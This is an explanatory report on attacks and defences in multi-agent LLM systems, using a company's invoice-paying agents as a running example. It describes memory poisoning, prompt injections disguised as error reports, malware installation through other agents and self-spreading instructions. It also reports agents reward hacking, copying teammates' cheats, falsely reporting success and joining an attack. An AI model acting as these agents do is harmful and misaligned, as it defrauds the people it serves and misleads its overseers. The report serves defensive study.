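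The long history changed Letta's results the most. Letta puts a small core memory into every prompt and searches the rest of its store when needed. In the mixed sequences that began with an empty memory, the agent followed the attacker in about 15% of later tasks, even when they came more than 30 sessions after the attack, while the effect faded in the other four systems. After the long history, Letta retrieved the hostile text in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and the agent never acted on it in 124 runs. Yang and colleagues think the harmless memories may affect what Letta promotes to its core memory and how it summarises new material.

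A similar drop occurred when the strengthened text was planted halfway through the single-area sequences. Letta's reach fell from 50.5% to 11.8%, although fewer sessions remained in which the attack could take effect. An agent with an empty memory seems easiest to poison, so a company might want to add trusted records to a new agent's memory before letting it read outside email.

A long history would probably protect the invoice company less than these figures suggest. The harmless conversations in the test were on general subjects and contained nothing that could be mistaken for the stationery supplier's account number. If the company's agent has only a few notes about that supplier, it is likely to retrieve a false one among them.

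### Warnings in the prompt

Since the models differ most when writing to memory, Pulipaka and colleagues tested four prompt-based ways to stop false memories from being saved. The first is a plain warning in the system prompt that tells the model not to save anything based on a document unless the user confirms it. The second is an optimised warning, which a program produced by repeatedly rewriting the plain one after seeing where it failed. The third, document marking, puts labels around outside content and a reminder after it. The fourth combines marking with the plain warning.

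The table shows how often each model saved false memories about conversations. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second is for an adaptive version.

| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Plain warning and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
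| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The plain warning stopped every attack on Gemini but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. Marking worked well for GPT-5.5 and Kimi but poorly for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. The optimised warning seemed to work across models against the original attack, but an adaptive attack raised Kimi's write rate tenfold and DeepSeek's from almost nothing to a quarter. For memories about agent actions, Kimi's rate under the same warning rose from 2.5% to 37.5%.

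The adaptive attack did worse than the original in several cells. The researchers had revised it with marked documents in mind and then used it against all four defences, so it was not the best possible attack on each. The zeros for Claude and Gemini are encouraging, but an attacker who tailored the attack to one of those models might do better.

With either kind of warning, every model still saved something at least 98.6% of the time when a user directly asked it to and attached no document. That test didn't cover useful facts that arrive in documents, which both warnings tell the model not to save unless the user asks or confirms. So the invoice company would lose some of the supplier details its agent now collects by itself.

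### Detecting the attack

A separate model can also scan each document before the assistant reads it. The best of five scanners, Gemma 4 26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the attacked documents and none of the clean ones. In more than 95% of cases, it located the planted passage precisely enough for software to remove it and keep the rest. The smallest scanner flagged only about 70% of attacked documents in two of the three collections. But all the planted passages were versions of 20 templates, most of them overt instructions to the model, so the results don't show whether a scanner would detect a plausible false statement. That kind of content got past the filters tested by Karunanidhi and by Dash and colleagues.

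Pulipaka and colleagues also looked for signs of the attack in models' internal activity. They trained small classifiers on the activity of six open models as they read 125 documents with and without an attack. The best type of classifier had a 93 to 99 percent chance of rating a random attacked document as more suspicious than a random clean one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier trained on one model did no better than guessing on another, but its chance rose to between 74 and 85 percent once the researchers mathematically aligned the two models' activity.

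These classifiers detect whether an attack is present, not whether it worked. They performed well on GPT-OSS-20B even though it saved no false memories in this test. They also need access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model over the internet would need the provider to run them.

Torres and colleagues also tested their saving policies with a retrieval screen, which can stop a false memory before the agent uses it. A language model drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or come from an untrusted source and contain instructions or unverifiable claims. With this screen, their loosest saving policy protected the agents about as well as the middle one. At the invoice company, the screen could catch the false account number if the supplier's real one were also in the agent's trusted memory. For a new supplier, it would have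 nothing to compare the number with.

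## Why do agents trust one another, and how does that trust fail?

In the invoice company's four-agent system, a false account number can travel from the records agent's memory to the bank without any other agent seeing the forged email. The records agent reports the number, the orchestrator puts it in a payment request, and the payment agent pays. Developers build in some of this trust on purpose, because a company would gain little from dividing work among agents that all repeated what the others had done. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a hierarchy in which agents carry out the orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them.

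### Five assumptions behind one payment

When the payment agent acts on the orchestrator's request, it relies on five assumptions. Any of them can be false while the others are true, so checking one does little to verify the others.

One reason agents trust one another is the assumption that messages from inside the system are safe. A company might filter incoming email but not the messages between its own agents. When the mail agent summarises a forged invoice as part of its normal work, it passes the attacker's account number to the orchestrator in an unfiltered internal message. The attacker doesn't need access to the internal channel.

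The payment agent also assumes that the sender is who it says it is. If agents identify themselves only in the text of their messages, anything that can send the payment agent a message can claim to be the orchestrator. That could include an intruder on the company's network or the hostile invoice scanner.

Even a correctly identified sender may claim a permission that nobody gave. For example, the orchestrator may tell the payment agent that the finance director has approved a payment above the usual limit, when it took that claim from the invoice itself and the director never approved the payment.

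An agent can also assume that another agent has already checked the content. The records agent compares the account number on an invoice only with its own note, which came from an earlier forged email, and reports a match. The orchestrator takes this to mean that the account belongs to the supplier. The records agent may itself have assumed that the mail agent had checked the sender.

Finally, the system may treat agreement between agents as independent evidence. Suppose three agents review the account number, and each has a 10% chance of accepting a false one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three accept it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all rely on the same poisoned note, the chance could be close to 10%, about the same as with a single review. Running the agents on different models may not make their errors independent, since the attacks that worked on the most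 resistant model in Gray Swan's competition often worked on the others too.

When these assumptions fail, the payment agent becomes a confused deputy. The attacker has no authority to spend the company's money, but the payment agent does, and it acts on the attacker's instruction because it arrives in a request from the orchestrator. In 2026, Microsoft added a category called inter-agent trust escalation to its taxonomy, which covers part of this problem. In these cases, a compromised agent asserts a false identity or exaggerates its permissions, and an orchestrator accepts the claim without checking it. Microsoft compares this with the confused deputy of traditional software, except that ordinary language causes the confusion instead of system calls. The category doesn't cover an agent that identifies itself correctly, claims no special permission and passes on a false account number.

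### Early attacks on teams of agents

The best-known early experiments date from 2025 and used models that developers have since replaced. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (March 2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov attacked AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page, and the attacker tried to make it download and run a malicious program.

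An orchestrator uses agents' reports of progress and errors to decide which agent should act next, and the attack exploited this. The researchers disguised hostile content as an error, so the agent that read it passed it on as a report about its own work. The orchestrator then tried to fix the supposed error, which could mean telling another agent to run the program. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering because the attacker's request ends up looking like a trusted agent's output.

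With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. When a user asked for the malicious action directly, the same model never carried it out and explicitly refused 72% of the time. Three older injection templates also failed almost completely. The attack is itself a form of indirect prompt injection, since a hostile web page redirects the agent, so this comparison shows only that a fake error worked better than those three templates. The agents may still have been vulnerable to other injections.

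The success rate also depended on how the malicious program reached the agents. When the web page contained the program itself, instead of leading the agents to download it, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 27% to 37% of AutoGen trials.

Some agents recognised the danger but did not prevent the harm. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, and a test of that agent alone would have recorded this as safe. The file-reading agent wrote some instead, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it.

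In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents install malware through instructions from a user, from hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. Of 18 models, 17 installed the malware when a user told them to, 15 when the instruction was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent asked. An earlier version of the paper gave the last result as 82.4%, a figure other writers still quote.

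The 100% in the final version is the share of models on which at least one attempt worked. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models obey other agents even when they resist the same command from elsewhere, but only three of the models had resisted either of the other routes. Llama 4 withstood both, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 withstood only the document attack. The remaining 15 failed all three tests.

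The experiment can't separate trust in another agent from the effects of cleaner wording and a more obedient role. When the command came from a user or a document, it was accompanied by manipulative text, which can make a model suspicious. The second agent received only the bare command, and its only job was to carry out what the first agent asked.

Lupinacci and colleagues also propose that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. They gave three of the models a narrower tool, meant only for testing network connections. Attacks on a single agent still worked, but the two-agent attack failed because the second agent used the network address in the request and ignored the rest. When they replaced the tool with a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the two-agent attack succeeded against all three. The first tool's limits had protected the system, which is a reason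 to give the payment agent a tool that can only pay existing suppliers.

### Names, labels and track records

Newer models still trust other agents based on what those agents appear to be. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark in which an orchestrator can consult four other agents. One has a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions, and the other three work for the user. The orchestrator usually sees a label for each agent, giving its model, its tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could make any of these labels false.

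In one task, a user asked for more disk space, and an installed cleaning tool was designed to delete every cache directory. An agent from another company, falsely labelled as a member of the orchestrator's family, was allowed to run it. The agent that really belonged to the family was only allowed to inspect the tool. Another agent checked the work after the deletion, and the orchestrator reported success.

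Across the benchmark, swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's response. Even when evidence from at least one other agent contradicted the risky agent, the orchestrator followed the risky agent's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness. The rate was 48.6% or 55.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the harness, and 92.0% with Kimi K3.

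These percentages cover only the cases in which a contradiction arose. Mao and colleagues found that the risky agent kept its authority after a contradiction in 760 of the 27,826 valid runs, or 2.7%. Systems that did badly on this measure could still do well overall. Kimi K3, for example, had the lowest score of all 16 systems for harm at the end of a task. The scores come from a language model, which agreed reasonably well with human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

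Consulting more agents didn't solve the problem. When the orchestrator had to consult all four, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%. Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried. Requiring verification before an action helped only if the harness returned enough of the agents' findings to the orchestrator.

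Models can judge other agents by their track records, which are better evidence than a label. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could identify the most reliable of four agents from a history of earlier exchanges. On one set of exam questions, most models chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, the leading models scored above 85%, while two small ones scored 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. A good record is still weak protection against memory poisoning, because the invoice company's records agent could be right about hundreds of suppliers and hold one false note about the stationery supplier.

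### Six agents and fourteen routes

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared attacks between agents with attacks from outside. Their system analyses financial documents using an orchestrator and five specialist agents, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. They identified 14 attack routes and tried 50 attack texts on each. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

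Attacks succeeded 43% of the time through tool results, 31% through messages between agents, 28% through manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination and 19% through hostile text typed in by a user. The tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. For each route, Paul and Nandy reported the highest rate among the three models, so the averages are higher than they would be for any one model unless the same model was always the most vulnerable.

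They then tested four defences, separately and together.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Content checks at each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
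| Monitoring of communication patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy give a combined success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, down from 31.2%. The lower figure doesn't follow from their results. There are three routes through user input, four through tool results, four through messages and three through the orchestrator, each with the same number of attempts, so the overall rate should be

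(3 × 3.8% + 4 × 4.6% + 4 × 1.2% + 3 × 3.4%) / 14 = 3.2%

The same calculation without the defences gives about 31%, as reported. The 4.2% figure equals the simple average of the rates for user input and tool results, which may be where it came from. The error makes the defences look slightly worse than they were.

A larger uncertainty is how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts to them. The researchers had revised their attack texts to get past the instructions in the prompt, but they then tested the defences with the same 50 texts per route. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks might do better. The table also shows that the content checks made no difference to attacks through messages, which is hard to explain because the checks were supposed to inspect every message entering or leaving an agent.

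The defences added only 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a 4.8-second workflow, but the classifier in the content checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

### What a signed message proves

Signing had the most striking effect in those tests, reducing successful attacks through messages by 91%. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, and the recipient rejects any message without a valid signature. Microsoft also recommends proving an agent's identity cryptographically, with credentials issued when the agent is set up. An orchestrator should not infer an agent's identity from its place in the workflow or grant it extra permissions because it claims a certain role.

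At the invoice company, signatures would stop an intruder or a hostile tool from posing as the orchestrator, unless it obtained the orchestrator's key. They would also show if anyone had altered a message on the way. They would not stop the fraud that begins with a forged email. The mail agent reads the email and signs its summary, the records agent signs its confirmation, and the orchestrator signs the payment request. Every signature is valid because the agents sent those messages themselves.

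Paul and Nandy argue that signing prevents attacks in which a compromised agent puts instructions in its output, because an attacker can't forge a signature by injecting instructions. But if the manipulated agent signs its own output, the injected instructions carry a valid signature. The low rate of 2.8% would make sense if the tests inserted hostile messages without signing them, or if recipients rejected some of the content based on the provenance record, which lists the agent that created a message, the task it was working on and the agents that contributed earlier. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the signature from that of the record.

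The record could be more useful than the signature here if it also included sources outside the system. A payment program could then detect that an account number came from an email and refuse to use it, as CaMeL's interpreter does. The company would have to protect the record from the agents, since a misled agent could mistakenly describe the number as verified.

### Identity, authority and truth

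*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates questions that a signature can seem to settle together. It describes a multi-agent system with three structures. The first shows which agents can message which others, the second whose approval each action needs, and the third which agents can request the action and whether the tool checks the approval before carrying it out. An agent may be able to forward an approval without the right to give one, or to request a payment without the right to authorise it.

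In their design, an approval consists of signed statements that apply to a particular action, object and period. Suppose the invoice company requires approval from any two of three parties before it changes a supplier's bank account: the purchasing manager, the finance officer and an outside account-checking service. The tool counts the valid signatures, and a second signature from the same party doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of such a rule by its authority cut,

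κ = min |Q|

where Q is any group whose joint approval is enough and |Q| is the number of signers in it. The cut is therefore the smallest number of signers that an attacker must compromise to get a false claim approved. It is 1 if any single signature is enough and 2 under the two-of-three rule.

This holds only if the signers have separate keys and the honest ones never sign a false claim. If three agents acted as signers and all relied on the poisoned note, each could mistakenly sign a false claim. The attacker would then defeat a rule with a cut of 2 by planting one false entry. The rule needs signers who check the account in different ways, such as a finance officer who calls the supplier on a number already on file.

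Zhu and colleagues also compared what models request with what a tool carries out. In 48 simulated tasks, an agent received an approval that didn't meet the rules. The table shows how often it requested the protected action anyway when the claim behind that action was false.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
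| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since a conventional program rejected every invalid approval. Still, they show that a company can make this guarantee without finding a model that never makes a wrong request. After 257 refusals, the researchers gave the agent an up-to-date copy of the official record, and it chose a safe alternative every time.

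The program could not check whether a properly approved claim was true. In a separate test, Llama 4 never requested or completed a false action when the attacker had compromised fewer signers than the rule required. Once the attacker had compromised enough signers, the false action went through in every case. This result covers only one model, and the researchers had excluded two others partly because of how they behaved in a pilot, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it would fail.

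Strong credentials can also make an agent more willing to act on a false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to act on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when a message carried authenticated proof of its sender's delegated authority than when the message was unsigned. The increase was similar for true claims. The agents could not tell which claims were true, so the increase reflects greater reliance on the credential rather than better judgement.

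Another experiment changed only the evidence about the sender's identity, and the effect varied by model. A verified identity made no difference to Claude, which never acted on the false claims, or to Llama, which acted on 98.3% of them. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero, but the model also acted on far fewer true claims. Adding identity information to a prompt therefore has no dependable effect on safety.

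A message's route seems to matter less than whether its wording changes along the way. When Zhu and colleagues sent agents the same final message by different routes, none of 27 comparisons met their test for a large difference, which required a change of at least 10 percentage points. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, the results varied widely. In one setup, switching routes reduced the rate of completed false actions by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 7 points for Llama. At the invoice company, rewriting could turn "the email gives this account number" into "this is the supplier's account number".

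### Permissions for each agent

Permissions limit what an agent can do, regardless of which messages it accepts. In the system Paul and Nandy tested, each agent had access only to the tools its role required, and software outside the model enforced the limits. For example, the agent that retrieved documents could not run code. No agent in their tests managed to use a tool outside its role. At the invoice company, the same approach would prevent a manipulated mail agent from making a payment itself.

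Permissions by role wouldn't prevent the mail agent from getting the payment agent to make a fraudulent payment. In the tests, they lowered the success rate of attacks through tool results from 43% to 34%, but had no effect on attacks through messages. The payment agent needs permission to make payments, and the fraud uses that permission for its normal purpose.

The invoice company could issue a narrower permission, similar to Hardy's capabilities, that covers a single payment. It would name one invoice, one amount and one account, and expire at the end of the day. The orchestrator could pass this permission to the payment agent but could not change the account or use the permission for another invoice. A program would issue it only after matching the invoice to a purchase order and the account to the supplier database. Zhu and colleagues' tool similarly checks an approval's scope and age.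 The remaining weak point is the database, which the records agent can change, so changes to bank details would need an independent check.

### The trade-off between trust and task success

Agents that share less and verify more may finish fewer tasks. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that greater trust between agents improves coordination but also leads them to reveal and authorise more than a task requires, which it calls the trust-vulnerability paradox.

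In their experiments, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. A project manager's agent might need a team's total salary cost, but not the members' names and individual pay. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, default or high, and measured the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the answer contained sensitive information beyond the permitted minimum. They ran 1,488 conversations across all the models, frameworks and scenarios. The table shows the results for one framework, AgentScope.

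| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this increase came from the experiment's design. The trust setting changed how strictly the software controlled disclosure and how much detail the agent gave, so agents should reveal more at higher settings. The framework also affected disclosure. At low trust, DeepSeek revealed too much in 12% of conversations in AgentScope and 38% in AutoGen.

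The evidence that trust improves task success is weaker. Xu and colleagues report that Llama's success rate was 71% with high trust, compared with about 22% with no trust and 5% with low trust. But their table lists the same three numbers as Llama's over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for success also shows over-exposure. The trade-off is plausible, particularly in tasks where the second agent needs a secret to proceed, but these figures don't measure it. In one study by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead with only 0.8% of the legitimate actions under a two-of-three approval rule, which is a clearer sign that limiting trust can hinder legitimate work.

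Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce exposure without lowering trust. The first split sensitive information among several agents so that no single agent could reveal all of it. This cut Llama's exposure rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15% because the additional exchanges between agents counted as slight exposure. The second added a guardian agent to check answers before they went out, which lowered Llama's high-trust rate to 36% and raised its low-trust rate to 9%. For DeepSeek, the guardian lowered both rates slightly.

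Urgent or unexpected requests led to over-exposure in 41% of conversations, compared with 20% for obvious impersonation attacks. An attacker might therefore do better with a routine-looking request marked urgent than with a false identity. The records agent at the invoice company could avoid much of this over-exposure by answering only "match" or "no match" when another agent asks about an account, however urgent the request.

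Another proposal is to adjust an agent's permissions according to the evidence about its reliability. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each agent on five aspects of trust, including the accuracy of its information and how well it keeps to its role. The system grants short-lived permissions only while the scores are high enough, and a very low score in one area pulls down the overall result. An agent that cooperates well but gives false information should therefore lose access to risky tools.

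The scores fall faster than they rise. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks, and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, its score in that area settles at

T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

When a failed check counts three times as much as a passed one, an agent that passes 90% of its checks gets a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% gets about 0.13. Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent whose information becomes unreliable enough will lose its high-risk permissions, and they confirm this in numerical simulations. They haven't tested the method on working language-model agents, and the proof assumes that the system has informative checks on whether an agent's claims are accurate.

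The invoice company lacks those checks. Even if it had them, one poisoned entry would barely change a score based on an agent's whole record. If the records agent is right about 99% of suppliers but wrong about the stationery supplier, the formula gives it a score of 0.97. It would then probably keep its permissions, and the payment agent would send the money to the attacker.

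## How does one compromised agent affect the rest?

At the invoice company, one false note is enough to mislead the payment agent. In a company with dozens of agents, a hostile instruction could also spread to agents whose work is unrelated to the original email. How far it spreads depends on how the agents are connected, and the harm depends on what checks an action must pass before it takes effect.

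### Routes between agents

A compromised agent can affect other agents most directly through the messages it sends. When the mail agent sends a summary to the orchestrator, only the orchestrator receives it, and the orchestrator may drop or reword the hostile part before passing anything on.

If all four agents share one memory store, a false note from the records agent can turn up in the work of an agent that has never exchanged a message with it. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), shared memory makes the damage much harder to undo than in a single-agent system.

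Shared files work in a similar way, and some carry more authority than a note. Many agents load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. In experiments reported in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents copied ideas from other agents into such files, where the text survived after the software cleared the agents' context windows.

An orchestrator that combines results can spread a compromise or stop it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models that learned to fool automatic tests instead of solving programming problems. They then had other models each merge the work of one such agent and three honest ones. The cheat almost never survived if an honest agent's code had passed the tests, but several of the merging models kept it when only the cheating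 agent had passed.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose that each time an affected agent contacts another, there is a 30% chance that the hostile instruction passes on. The figure is invented, but it shows why the pattern of connections matters. In a line of agents, the instruction must survive every handoff, so the chance that it gets through three of them is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

If the affected agent is instead a hub with five contacts, it affects 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 agents on average, and the chance that it affects at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If each of those agents also has five new contacts, the second round adds an average of 2.25 more. Papadopoulos and colleagues' general rule is that an instruction tends to spread exponentially when agents have more than 1/p contacts, where p is the chance of passing it on. When p is 30%, that means four or more contacts.

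The calculation assumes that handoffs are independent, which is unlikely if all the agents run on the same language model. In the extreme case, any instruction that works on one agent works on all of them, and a malicious instruction would reach the end of the chain 30% of the time instead of 2.7%.

Averages also hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced 318 infected agents across 12 simulated runs and found that 53% infected no other agents, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Growth slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained, another effect the simple model omits.

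The model also assumes that the instruction stays the same and that nothing contradicts it. Real agents reword what they pass on, and an agent with several sources may notice that one conflicts with the rest. The number of affected agents also doesn't measure the harm. At the invoice company, one misled payment agent matters more than several misled agents that can only read email.

### Instructions that copy themselves

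*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), an early study of how attacks spread between agents, used hostile text containing instructions for each agent to pass it on. In a line of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history than when every agent saw all of it. With a shared history, the text could still reach later agents even if an agent in the middle ignored it.

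Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The injected text reached all 10 agents in a small town after about 5 turns, and all 50 in a larger one after about 11. This happened only when the text made the agents' memory system rank it as important; otherwise the infection soon died out. As a defence, the researchers labelled each agent's output so that other agents would not mistake it for a user's request. The label wasn't enough by itself, but it greatly reduced the spread when they combined it with other defences.

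Papadopoulos and colleagues tested newer models in August 2026, using six agents that shared a programming project. One agent started with a belief and a drive to spread it. The harmful belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily.

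When the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to convince the rest, the belief usually didn't spread past the second agent. In longer chains, the message often kept spreading but gradually lost its original meaning because each agent reworded it. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. Such warnings can fail against an attacker who adapts, and some of them did in the memory tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

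### How network structure changes the result

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared five network patterns. The attacker could place content only where an outward-facing agent would read it, such as on a web page. The target was a different agent, which could change files and run commands but took no input from outside. The researchers tested three frameworks and three models, with 50 runs for each combination of settings. Some attacks were meant to make the target do something harmless but irrelevant, and others to make it do damage, such as deleting files.

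The table shows average success rates across the frameworks and models.

| Pattern | How the agents connect | Irrelevant action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Through one central agent | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | Through a hierarchy | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | In a circle | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | In a line | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | Through many overlapping links | 55% | 48% |

Individual results ranged from 40% to 78%. Stars and trees were the most vulnerable, which Liang and colleagues attribute to central agents that relay an instruction with little loss. In chains and meshes, agents had more opportunities to reword or filter it. But the chain offered far less protection than the simple model would suggest. Attacks on it succeeded 59% of the time, which implies a success rate of about 84% per handoff if there were three independent handoffs. The choice of model made more difference than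 the pattern, with average success rates of 50% for GPT-4o and 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which are now old.

The researchers also attacked two widely used applications, one for research and one for financial trading, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios within ten rounds of refinement. In two of the failures, the hostile content was saved in a report that no agent read again. In the third, the system converted its input into tables of numbers, which left little room for an instruction. Limiting messages between the invoice company's agents to fixed fields would have a similar effect, though a false account number would still get through.

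The chain did comparatively well against Liang and colleagues' attack but was the weakest pattern in a customer-service task in *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026). *MESA* replaced the messages on one connection at a time with false but relevant information. This made the system's final decision wrong about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh.

The likely reason is that an instruction can lose force each time an agent in the chain restates it, while a false fact persists unless an agent corrects it, and agents in a chain often have no second source to check it against. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they replaced some agents' answers with biased ones. The biased answers affected later decisions most in sequential networks and least in densely connected ones. In star networks, they had more effect at the centre than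 at the edge.

A compromised agent's effect also depends on how a company divides information among its agents. In the customer-service task, each agent saw only the records its role required, so the agents could not check one another's reports. When Li, Domico and colleagues had identical agents debate a question that all of them could see, the highest average attack success rate was only about 7%. The invoice company resembles the customer-service task because only its records agent looks up bank accounts. Restricting access protects private data and limits what a compromised agent can reach, but it also prevents the other agents from noticing a false account number.

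Some connections therefore need more protection than others. In the customer-service task, the most dangerous 20% of connections accounted for 59% of successful attacks. Li, Domico and colleagues ranked connections without attacking the system, using the system's layout and the effect of removing each connection or blanking its messages. Checking the top fifth of the ranking with a detector prevented 32% of attacks, compared with 14% for connections chosen at random. Most attacks still got through, so the ranking can help defenders choose which connections to check when they can't check them all, but it isn't a complete defence.

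The position of a compromised agent can matter even more in large populations. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that had already agreed to use one of two words, then added agents that always used the other. In the most uneven network, overturning the convention took a median of 3% of the population with these agents in the best-connected positions, 16% with them in random positions, and 35% with them in the least-connected positions. The task was a word game, so the percentages don't apply to payments, but they are a reason to protect the orchestrator first.

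### Checks before an action takes effect

A defence that inspects messages has to detect hostile content on every route it could take, and missing it once may be enough for the attack to succeed. A check immediately before the tool call covers all the routes, because they all lead to that call.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested whether checks before execution stop a compromised agent from causing a real action. Their system had a supervisor, a researcher that gathered information, a validator that approved or rejected requests, and an executor that could change a database of emails. Before acting, the executor could require a signed approval for that task and consult a separate policy on which actions were allowed. They ran each of 60 tasks three times, and 24 of the tasks were unsafe.

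In one attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that approved everything. Every unsafe action went ahead without the two checks, a signed approval and a policy. With both on, none did, although the validator was still compromised. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action, but the signed approval alone made no difference because the attacker also held the signing key. Signatures can still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the researchers didn't test that.

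The validator was set up to fail every time, so its 100% failure rate does not indicate how often an attacker could deceive a real one. In a second attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval. This never led to an unsafe action, even without the checks, but it caused the validator to block about half of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model that removed forged approvals before they reached the validator cut that share to 7%. The validator then wrongly approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy also stopped those.

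These results come from one model and one system, and the forged approval was easy to spot. The check also depends on its policy, and a rule that simply allows the payment agent to pay suppliers would let the invoice fraud through.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Bad conduct can also spread among agents without an outside attacker. According to Greenblatt (2026), in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI test agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on an evaluation, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

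Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking spreads among agents in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

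Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also cheated without one. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work.

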